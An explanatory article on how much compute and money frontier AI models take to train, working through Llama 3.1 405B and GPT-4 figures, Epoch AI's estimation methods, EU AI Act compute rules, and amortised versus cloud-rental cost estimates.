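# What frontier AI models cost to train, and the expected 10-fold to 100-fold increase in training compute

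## What goes into training a frontier model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable or most compute-intensive in existence when it is released. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra are examples from 2023. Developers build such models by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and the total number of operations is the model's training compute. Compute costs money, and more of it has tended to produce better models, so forecasts about AI are often forecasts about compute. In 2023 and 2024, government papers and company leaders predicted that the next models would use ten to a hundred times as much compute as GPT-4. This is hard to check because developers rarely publish the compute or cost of their best models, so outsiders have to estimate both from hardware, prices and leaks.

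Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is an exception. It gives the size, training data, hardware and compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a model roughly on a par with GPT-4. Most of the worked numbers below come from that model.

### Pre-training and post-training

A language model is, in effect, a very long formula full of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the process of setting them. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

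Pre-training comes first and has traditionally taken most of the compute. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The training algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly, so that the continuation that really followed becomes more likely next time. The text arrives in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Meta's tokens average 3.94 characters on a sample of English. Meta used 15.6 trillion of them. Had all of that been English, it would have come to about 61 trillion characters, or some 120 million novels of half a million characters each. (In fact about half was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% multilingual text.)

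The result is a model that continues text well but does not behave like an assistant. Post-training, meaning all training after pre-training, makes it behave like one. Meta did this in several rounds, training the model on example answers and on human preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has since become a much larger part of post-training. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

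Post-training's share of compute is changing. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, reported that pre-training used the vast majority of compute. That was still true of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, whose reinforcement learning took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). But post-training's share probably rises with the size of the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a joint formula for pre-training and reinforcement learning, tried 400 ways of splitting each budget between them, and found that the best share for reinforcement learning increased with total compute.

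*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models cost $2.6 million and ran on thousands of chips at once. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, for a total of roughly 3 billion tokens. About a hundred such steps use as many tokens as the pre-training of GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship model in 2020.

### Counting the operations

One addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP is the unit of training compute. For pre-training, the count follows almost directly from parameters and tokens. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, set out the reasoning. Each token passes forward through the model and meets each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how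 to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula leaves out attention, a part of the calculation that typically accounted for less than 10% of the total in models of that period. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta reports.

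Parameter count alone is a poor guide to the size of a training run, because compute scales with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has only 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it trained on 52 times as many tokens and so used about 120 times the compute.

Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. An increase from 10^23 to 10^25 is two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold.

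### Chips, clusters and chip-hours

The operations run on AI chips, mostly NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. A chip's main specification is its peak speed in operations per second, usually written FLOP/s. People often confuse this with FLOP, which measures the amount of work. NVIDIA lists a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, the chip Meta used, at the 16-bit precision common in training.

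No real training run reaches that peak speed. Meta achieved about 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip on its main configuration, or about 41% of the peak. This share, called utilisation, ranged from 38% to 43% across the stages of the run. It falls short of 100% mainly because the chips have to work together. At 16 bits each, the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B fill 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model has to be spread across many chips. The chips pass intermediate results to one another over a network, and some sit idle until results arrive. Adding chips can lower utilisation further, and Meta's slipped from 43% on 8,192 chips to 41% on 16,384.

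At 400 trillion FLOP/s, one H100 would need about 3,000 years to do the work, so developers link thousands of chips into a cluster. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, eight to a server. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone can draw about 11.5 megawatts. A cluster that size breaks down often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs, not counting those from bad memory, software bugs and network faults.

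The natural unit for all this is the chip-hour, one chip in use for one hour. It connects compute to hardware:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds)

For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives about 26 million GPU-hours. Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page reproduces, lists 30.84 million. The gap of about 4 million, or 15%, probably reflects post-training, slower stages and time lost to failures. That gap is small by the standards of this subject, but Meta disclosed nearly everything about this model.

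### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter and training token counts in 2020, but published neither for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps the most widely used database of training-compute estimates, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It inferred this figure from the hardware and the length of the run, and rates it as low-precision.

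Taken at face value, the two figures mean that GPT-4 used 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3, an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude. People often round this to a hundredfold, which may not be wrong given the uncertainty in the GPT-4 figure. The rounding matters mainly when people use this increase to project the next one. Ten times GPT-4's compute is about 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a hundred times is about 2 × 10^27, whereas another 67-fold increase would reach 1.4 × 10^27.

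### Compute, money and capability

A model's size, cost and quality are separate quantities, and any one of them can increase tenfold without the others doing so. Public debate tends to treat "ten times bigger", "ten times more expensive" and "ten times better" as one claim.

Training costs rise more slowly than compute mainly because chips improve. NVIDIA (2022) listed the H100, on preliminary figures, at 3.2 times the peak 16-bit speed of its predecessor, the A100. Newer chips cost more, but the price usually rises less than the speed. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that OpenAI used up $4 million of hardware value over the whole development of GPT-3, including experiments, and $90 million over that of GPT-4. So the cost rose about 22-fold while compute rose 67-fold. The long-run improvement in hardware accounts for most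 of that difference. Cottier and colleagues use a trend in which a dollar of hardware buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year. Over the 34 months between the two releases, that compounds to roughly 2.5 times as much, which by itself would have limited the rise in cost to about 27-fold.

Reinforcement learning can cost more per operation than pre-training, because it spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, therefore assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning when they convert FLOP into dollars.

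Dollar figures are also more ambiguous than FLOP counts, because they depend on which expenses are included. For GPT-4's final training run, the one that produced the released model, Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million counting only electricity and the hardware value used up, and $800 million counting the purchase of the cluster. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to final runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's company-wide spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures are compatible because they count different things, but readers learn very little from a headline that quotes one without defining it.

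Capability is the hardest of the three to measure because it has no natural unit. Meta's three Llama 3.1 models can be compared fairly directly, because one company built them at the same time, on the same type of chip, with similar methods. The table lists compute figures from Epoch AI, Meta's chip-hours and two test scores for each model. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems.

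| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chip-hours | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.46 million | 69.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.0 million | 83.6% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.84 million | 87.3% | 73.8% |

From the smallest model to the largest, compute rises 53-fold. Chip-hours, which stand in for cost here because the chips are the same, rise only 21-fold. And the MMLU score goes from 69.4% to 87.3%. One could call that a quarter better, or one could say that the model makes well under half as many mistakes, and nothing in the data settles which description is right. Certainly neither is "53 times better". (The comparison somewhat flatters the small models, since Meta used the largest one to improve them during post-training.)

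Capability can also rise with little or no extra compute. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations. According to research that the UK government cited in 2023, it roughly halved compute requirements each year. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. At that rate, a model trained with ten times the compute of one from a year earlier has about twenty times the effective compute.

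Anyone who tracked only the size of pre-training runs would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The newsletter SemiAnalysis says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvement from post-training alone. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* series also reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it.

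### Why developers scaled up, and why governments took notice

Developers kept scaling up because larger models had kept performing better. Between 2018 and early 2020, the largest language models grew from 100 million parameters to 17 billion, and Brown and colleagues observed that each increase had brought improvements. They then built GPT-3, ten times larger than any earlier model of its type, and found that it could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, whereas the usual approach had required further training on thousands of examples. The gains were also partly predictable. Prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, a pattern called a scaling law, so a company can run small tests before deciding whether to pay for a large training run. Meta fitted its curve on runs of at most 10^22 FLOP and used it to choose the size of a model that took 3,800 times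 as much compute. Meta published its forecast of the model's performance on one science-question test, and the forecast was only slightly too low. In a 2024 review of compute trends, Epoch AI estimated that scale accounted for about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models.

Governments began to follow the same numbers in 2023. The UK government's summit paper reported that the compute used in training had grown 55-million-fold in a decade, and that development costs, then in the tens of millions of pounds, would soon reach hundreds of millions or even billions. It also warned that nobody could reliably predict which new abilities a larger model would gain. Compute appeals to regulators because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act later set a threshold for closer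 regulation at 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's estimated total. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated to be at or above that threshold.

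## How is training compute estimated when the developer does not disclose it?

A legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP is useful only if somebody knows how much compute was used to train a model, and outsiders usually don't. Epoch AI labels only nine of its 33 estimates above that threshold "high-precision". For another eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, it gives no number and says only that they are probably above the threshold.

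The method depends on what has leaked or what the developer has revealed. Researchers can estimate the number of operations used in training from the model's size and the amount of training text, or from the chips used and the length of the run. Without either set of information, they can make a much rougher estimate from the model's test scores or a remark about its cost.

### Counting operations

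In the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, the forward pass through the model accounts for 2 of the 6, and working out how to adjust the parameters accounts for the other 4. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that working out the adjustments takes two calculations at each layer. One finds how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed. The other finds how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which is used in the calculation for the layer before it. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the total is 2 + 2 + 2. Updating the parameters adds almost nothing, since it happens once per batch of text, and Meta's batches for Llama 3.1 405B reached 16 million tokens.

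Both inputs to the formula are easy to misread. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which large parts of the model are divided into sub-networks (the experts) and each token passes through only a few of them, so most of the parameters are not used on any given token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the group's database, therefore counts only the active parameters, the ones used on a given token. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active, and Microsoft pre-trained its base model on 30 trillion tokens, according to Lockwood's notes on the model. With the active parameters, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that pre-training. With all trillion parameters, it would give 1.8 × 10^26, about 29 times as much.

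The token count has to include repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to calculate compute under the AI Act, give the example of a small model trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. An estimator who looked only at the size of the dataset would underestimate the token count by a factor of 164.

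### Counting chip time

The hardware method rearranges the earlier formula for chip-hours, and it needs no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

OpenAI disclosed that training the large version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older NVIDIA chip. Epoch AI multiplied that time by the chip's peak 16-bit speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, and estimated the training compute at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

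Two of the inputs to that calculation, the number format and the utilisation, are guesses. OpenAI had not disclosed the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic because a large company had trained the model in 2020. A wrong guess can cause a large error because chips run faster on shorter numbers. NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits, double its 16-bit speed. Utilisation is less of a concern. Epoch AI collected published figures for large language models that ranged from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, and its guide now treats 30–50% as typical for large runs. If utilisation is the only unknown, the estimate will rarely be off by more than a factor of two. Counting operations avoids this assumption, and Epoch AI prefers that method when it has the information to use either.

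### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta published enough to test the two methods against each other. Counting operations gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For the hardware method, 30.84 million H100-hours is 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 41% utilisation, that gives

1.11 × 10^11 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

So the hardware estimate is nearly a fifth higher. This is the same discrepancy that appeared earlier in the chip-hours, and about half of it arises because the factor of 6 leaves out attention, the computation that relates each token to the others in its passage. NVIDIA estimates the work for one passage at 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP in its instructions for benchmarking this model. With passages of 8,192 tokens, that is about 6.5 operations per parameter per token, or 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP over the full 15.6 trillion tokens.

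The remaining 9% or so probably reflects a late stage of pre-training, as well as post-training and breakdowns. That stage used passages of up to 131,072 tokens, for which attention takes a much larger share of the computation. Microsoft's copy of the model card gives only a total for each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 9% each cause accounts for.

If Meta had not disclosed its utilisation, assuming the typical 30–50% would have given a range of 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is precise enough for most purposes. The European Commission asks for estimates accurate only to within 30%, even though developers can see their own logs.

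### GPT-4 from a leak

OpenAI has published none of these inputs for GPT-4. Outside estimates rely mostly on a July 2023 SemiAnalysis report, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. Patel and Wong (2023) wrote in it that they had gathered the information "from many sources". They put the details behind a paywall, but these appeared on Twitter and Pastebin almost at once. According to the summary in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 was a mixture of 16 experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, and it was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Each token passed through two experts of roughly 111 billion parameters each. Adding the parameters that every token uses gives the leaked figure of about 280 billion active parameters.

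Counting operations then gives

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

(Anyone who uses the full 1.8 trillion parameters gets 1.4 × 10^26, more than six times as much.)

The leaked details also covered the hardware, about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% of their peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. That makes 54 to 60 million chip-hours and 1.9 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The middle of the FLOP range is again 2.2 × 10^25.

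| | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4, from the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | about 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | about 13 trillion |
| Compute by counting operations | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 54–60 million (A100) |
| Peak speed per chip, FLOP/s | 989 trillion | 312 trillion |
| Utilisation | 38–43% | 32–36% |
| Compute by counting chip time | 4.2–4.7 × 10^25 | 1.9–2.4 × 10^25 |

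The match for GPT-4 is weak evidence, even though it is closer than the one for Llama, because all the GPT-4 numbers come from the same leak. If the sources were wrong about the model, they could easily have been wrong about the cluster too.

Another problem is that utilisation is itself calculated from an operation count. NVIDIA's formula divides the operations the model requires by the product of the number of chips, the time and the peak speed. The "32–36%" given for GPT-4 was therefore probably derived from an operation count, and multiplying it by the chips, time and peak speed simply returns that count. If so, the agreement shows little more than correct arithmetic. Meta's figures allow a stronger check because Meta gave the speed of particular stages in one document and the total chip-hours in another, which is also why a gap could appear.

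There is some evidence from outside the leak, though none of it is clear-cut. A few weeks before the SemiAnalysis report, George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. The Decoder reported that Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same. Hotz's total of 1.76 trillion parameters is almost identical to the leaked total, but his layout is different, and compute depends on the layout. If each token went through two of his larger experts, the model would have at least 440 billion active parameters, and training it would have taken at least 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

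Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, came close to confirming GPT-4's scale in a speech in March 2024. AIwire (2024) reports that Huang said GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and would take a thousand years to train on a single chip. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* gives the number of operations behind that calculation as 30 billion quadrillion, or 3 × 10^25. Huang may well have known the true figures, since NVIDIA made the chips, but he may also have been repeating, in round numbers, estimates that had been on the internet for eight months.

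A rival company supplies one more clue. Inflection AI stated that its Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, and it had earlier reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI assumes that the better model took at least as much as its predecessor. If so, and if the 40% is right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25. (Inflection didn't have OpenAI's logs either, as far as anyone knows.)

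Taken together, these hints suggest that 2 × 10^25 is within a factor of two of the true figure, and more likely slightly too low than slightly too high.

### Working backwards from test scores and prices

Outsiders have not known the size of most of Anthropic's Claude models or the details of the clusters used to train them. Epoch AI therefore estimates their training compute by comparing their test scores with those of models whose compute is public. For each of several tests, it fits an S-shaped curve relating those models' scores to their compute, then reads off the compute that corresponds to Claude's score. The estimate is the median across tests. Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Older models used less efficient methods and needed more compute for the same score, so including them would make the estimate for Claude too high.

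The group tested this procedure on models whose training compute it already knew, hiding the true values. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2 was close, at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP against a true 3.0 × 10^24, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2.

Training compute can also be estimated from a remark about cost. Dividing the cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware method converts to FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI based its figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on comments from Anthropic that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which could mean a ninefold range of compute.

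| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 (range 1.1–10 × 10^25) | Comments on cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Assumed scale-up from 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (range 5–20 × 10^25) | Larger than 3.5 Sonnet; comparison with other companies' models |

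The estimates in this table come from different methods, so the table is not a reliable history of Anthropic's training runs. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes out slightly below its predecessor only because Epoch AI estimated one from a price and the other from exam results. The Opus 4 figure is a guess based on an estimate for an earlier model.

Different methods can give very different estimates for the same model, as they do for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on test scores. In separate work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. At 40% utilisation, that implies 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or two to nine times the figure on the list. The hardware-based estimate deserves more trust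 here because Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP. Test scores are also a weak guide for the strongest models, because the S-shaped curves relating scores to compute flatten towards the top, where a large difference in compute may change a score by only a point or two.

Test-based estimates are also unreliable when a model works differently from those used to fit the curve. Reasoning models such as o1 use extra compute while answering, which raises their scores without any increase in training compute. Epoch AI doesn't impute a figure for them, which is the main reason o1 and o3 have no number. An estimate based on test scores can't serve as evidence that compute raises test scores, so Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any analysis of that question.

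### How wrong could an estimate be?

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three grades, and each grade corresponds to a 90% confidence interval. The last column below shows these intervals for a model with a central estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Grade | Margin | Typical evidence | Range for 2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold either way | Developer reported the inputs, or all but the utilisation | 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 |
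| Likely | 10-fold | An important detail is ambiguous, such as the number format | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31-fold | Estimator had to assume plausible hardware and run length | 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 |

The guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative entry. (The same estimate is labelled "low-precision" on the list of large models, which uses different grades.) The grade is best read as a label for the kind of evidence, in this case secondhand reports, and the margin as a default for everything in that category. Taken literally, the margin would allow GPT-4 to have used less compute than Llama 3.1 8B, or more than Grok-3, a 2025 model that Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26. Neither is believable, given the evidence above. A single grade also covers a model's compute, parameters and data together, and is set by whichever is least certain.

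### What counts as training compute?

Missing information makes training compute hard to estimate. For models from 2025 and 2026, people can also reasonably disagree about which operations to include, and even full disclosure by developers would not settle this.

Nearly all the compute used to train a model like GPT-3 went into a single pre-training run. With reinforcement learning, an estimate also has to include the compute used to generate training data, because the model generates its own. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Generation is therefore a quarter of the combined compute if the developer trains on everything the model generates. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, generation is about three-quarters, and an estimate that counts only the training passes will miss most of the compute.

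Outsiders can rarely tell which case applies. Epoch AI assumed that the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o-series used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model, which was GPT-4o or its smaller version. GPT-4o's own training compute was uncertain by a factor of five.

Game-playing systems raised the same problem years earlier. Most of the training compute for Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero went to simulated games, which generated their training data. Epoch AI excludes both systems from its preferred trend for the largest models because those two alone would change the trend.

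The European Commission has had to define what counts as training compute, since developers need to know whether they have crossed its threshold. It generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by another model), even if some of that data is discarded. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If a developer merges several models into one, the compute used to train each of them counts.

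These rules exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data is publicly accessible, because nobody can reliably tell such data from other public text. They also exclude compute used for safety tests, for failed experiments that taught the researchers something but did not change the model, and for reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

The exclusion with the largest effect is for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The larger model's training compute doesn't count towards the small model's total. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was trained with help from the 405B model, which took 53 times as much compute. Whether to count the larger model's compute is a matter of convention, but including it could raise the small model's total more than 50-fold. In principle, a company could train an enormous model,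 never release it, and sell a distilled version with a low official compute figure. This may be why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, specified that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "not trained in any way that involved a larger or ...", which Epoch AI quotes beside its estimate.

The European Commission and Epoch AI both count every operation equally, whatever its number format. But an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so two runs with the same FLOP total can differ twofold in the chip time they need.

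Which model took more compute can depend on whether the estimate includes experiments. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 by the usual count, which excludes them. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more when they are included, because OpenAI's research computing budget was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, nearly double the 2024 figure.

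## What did GPT-4 cost to train?

Published figures range from $40 million to $800 million. OpenAI's only public figure comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman. When someone at an MIT event in 2023 asked whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, he said it had cost more, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He didn't say which costs he was including.

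Most of the other figures are based on the SemiAnalysis leak, so they differ mainly in what they count. The calculations below use the leak's figure of 25,000 A100s and 57 million chip-hours, the midpoint of its range. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, written for Epoch AI more than two years after the leak, Lee (2025) still used the leaked run length of 90 to 100 days. If the leak overstated the chip-hours by half, the estimates for the training run are too high by the same proportion.

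### The hardware value that the run used up

The $40 million figure comes from Cottier and colleagues, who built the most detailed public model of training costs. They applied it to 41 AI models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. A cluster is still useful after a training run, but it is worth less because newer chips do more per dollar. They therefore estimated the amortised cost, which includes only the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity.

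Hardware loses value at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so it keeps about 72% of its value after one year. This rate is equivalent to the 1.4-fold yearly growth in price-performance (computation per dollar of hardware) mentioned earlier.

The calculation starts with the purchase price. An A100 cost about $15,000. Cottier and colleagues multiply this by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers:

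acquisition cost per chip = $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600

For 25,000 chips, that makes $766 million, which is in line with their $800 million estimate for the whole cluster.

OpenAI didn't train GPT-4 on brand-new hardware, so the next step finds what a chip was worth when the run began:

start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

NVIDIA released the A100 in May 2020, and the cost model adds 90 days for delivery. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so a 95-day run would have started around May 2022, about 1.75 years after the first deliveries. By then the value of each chip, including its share of the server and network, had fallen to about $17,400.

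The last step finds the value lost during the run:

amortised hardware cost = start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so 57 million chip-hours is about 6,507 chip-years. The product 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32, the share of its value that a chip loses in a year if the loss follows a straight line. (The true curve gives 28% over a full year, but the difference is negligible over three months.) Using chip-hours also means that the formula still works when outsiders know a model's compute but not its cluster size or run length. For GPT-4:

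$17,400 × 6,507 × 0.322 ≈ $36.5 million

Electricity has its own formula:

energy cost = chip-hours × rated power per chip × 75% × 1.1 × electricity price

A GPU draws an average of 75% of its rated power during training. The factor of 1.1 covers cooling and power distribution in a large company's data centre. At roughly 0.8 kilowatts per chip (including its share of the server) and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $3 million. This brings the total to $39.5 million, which rounds to the published $40 million.

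The amortised cost is a twentieth of the purchase price because the cluster had already lost over 40% of its value before the run began, and the run used up about 8% of the remaining $436 million.

### How accurate is the $40 million?

For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, which would be $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. The number of chip-hours is the largest source of uncertainty, followed by chip prices.

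A faster depreciation rate has two effects that partly offset each other. The run uses up a larger share of the hardware's value, but the hardware is worth less when the run starts. Lowering the rate from 0.14 to 0.10 reduces the hardware part of GPT-4's cost to about $31 million, and raising the rate to 0.18 increases it to about $40 million.

Actual chip prices may not have followed the formula, though. Cottier and colleagues list the A100 at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, a fall of 17%, but their rate implies a fall of nearly half. If the whole cluster had lost value that slowly, the GPT-4 run would have used up only about $15 million of the hardware's value. These seem to be prices for new chips, and used ones probably sold for less, so I wouldn't replace the estimate with this one.

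The cost model can also be tested against two cases in which developers reported both their computing resources and their costs. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, its 2022 replication of GPT-3, implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the amortised estimate is $0.7 million. For BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model, the final run's share of the project's grant comes to about $1.2 million, while the amortised estimate is $0.8–0.9 million. Both estimates are too low, which suggests that $40 million is nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the middle, although two cases are limited evidence.

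### What the same chip-hours cost to rent

Renting makes the calculation much simpler:

cloud-price cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The Decoder's summary of the leak put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $63 million. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online repost of the leaked details, says this figure assumes a price of "about $1 per A100 hour" and covers only this training run. At exactly $1 per hour, 57 million chip-hours would cost $57 million, so a total of $63 million implies a price of about $1.11 per chip-hour.

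The repost also puts the cost of repeating the pre-training in mid-2023 at roughly $21 million, using 8,192 H100s for about 55 days. That looks optimistic, because it would require about 56% utilisation at 16-bit precision, and Meta later managed 38–43% on the same type of chip. At Meta's rate, the cost would be nearer $30 million. Even so, a year after OpenAI trained GPT-4, newer chips had roughly halved the cost of repeating the pre-training.

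The best-known rental estimate is $78 million, from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey of the field. Epoch AI researchers calculated it by multiplying GPT-4's chip-hours by a rental price that matched the chip, the date and the likely cloud provider, Microsoft. By default they used the price for a three-year commitment, because cloud companies had quoted them prices well below the public list. The report's chart gives $78,352,034 in inflation-adjusted dollars, but the method isn't precise enough to justify eight digits. The estimate works out to $1.37 per hour for 57 million chip-hours.

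Different people's rental estimates can agree quite well when the inputs are public. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the cloud company Lambda estimated that GPT-3 cost over $4.6 million to train. Stanford HAI's estimate is $4.3 million.

Estimates based on cloud rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as those from the amortised method. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary of their work, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues point out that many frontier developers own their hardware, so public rental prices overstate what they pay. But rental prices also cover the provider's buildings, maintenance and staff, which the amortised figure omits. Somebody has to pay those costs, so only part of the gap is the provider's profit.

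A footnote in the UK government's 2023 paper gives a lower figure for GPT-4's compute, which "reportedly cost $50m". The footnote gives no source or method, so it is unclear whether this is a rental price or an amortised cost. Another footnote cites Altman's figure of more than $100 million. The two figures are compatible if the lower one covers only the compute for the final run and Altman's covers more of the project.

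### Gemini Ultra and the choice of method

The choice between these methods can change which of two models looks more expensive. Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million by Stanford HAI's rental method, about 2.4 times as much as GPT-4, but $30 million by the amortised method, a quarter less than GPT-4.

The difference comes from Google's chips. Google designs its own TPUs and rents them out but doesn't sell them, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimated what a TPU v4 costs Google in two ways, getting about $2,200 from manufacturing costs and about $12,100 from the price of a GPU with equivalent performance. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200. Using the higher price would more than double the hardware cost of a model trained on that chip.

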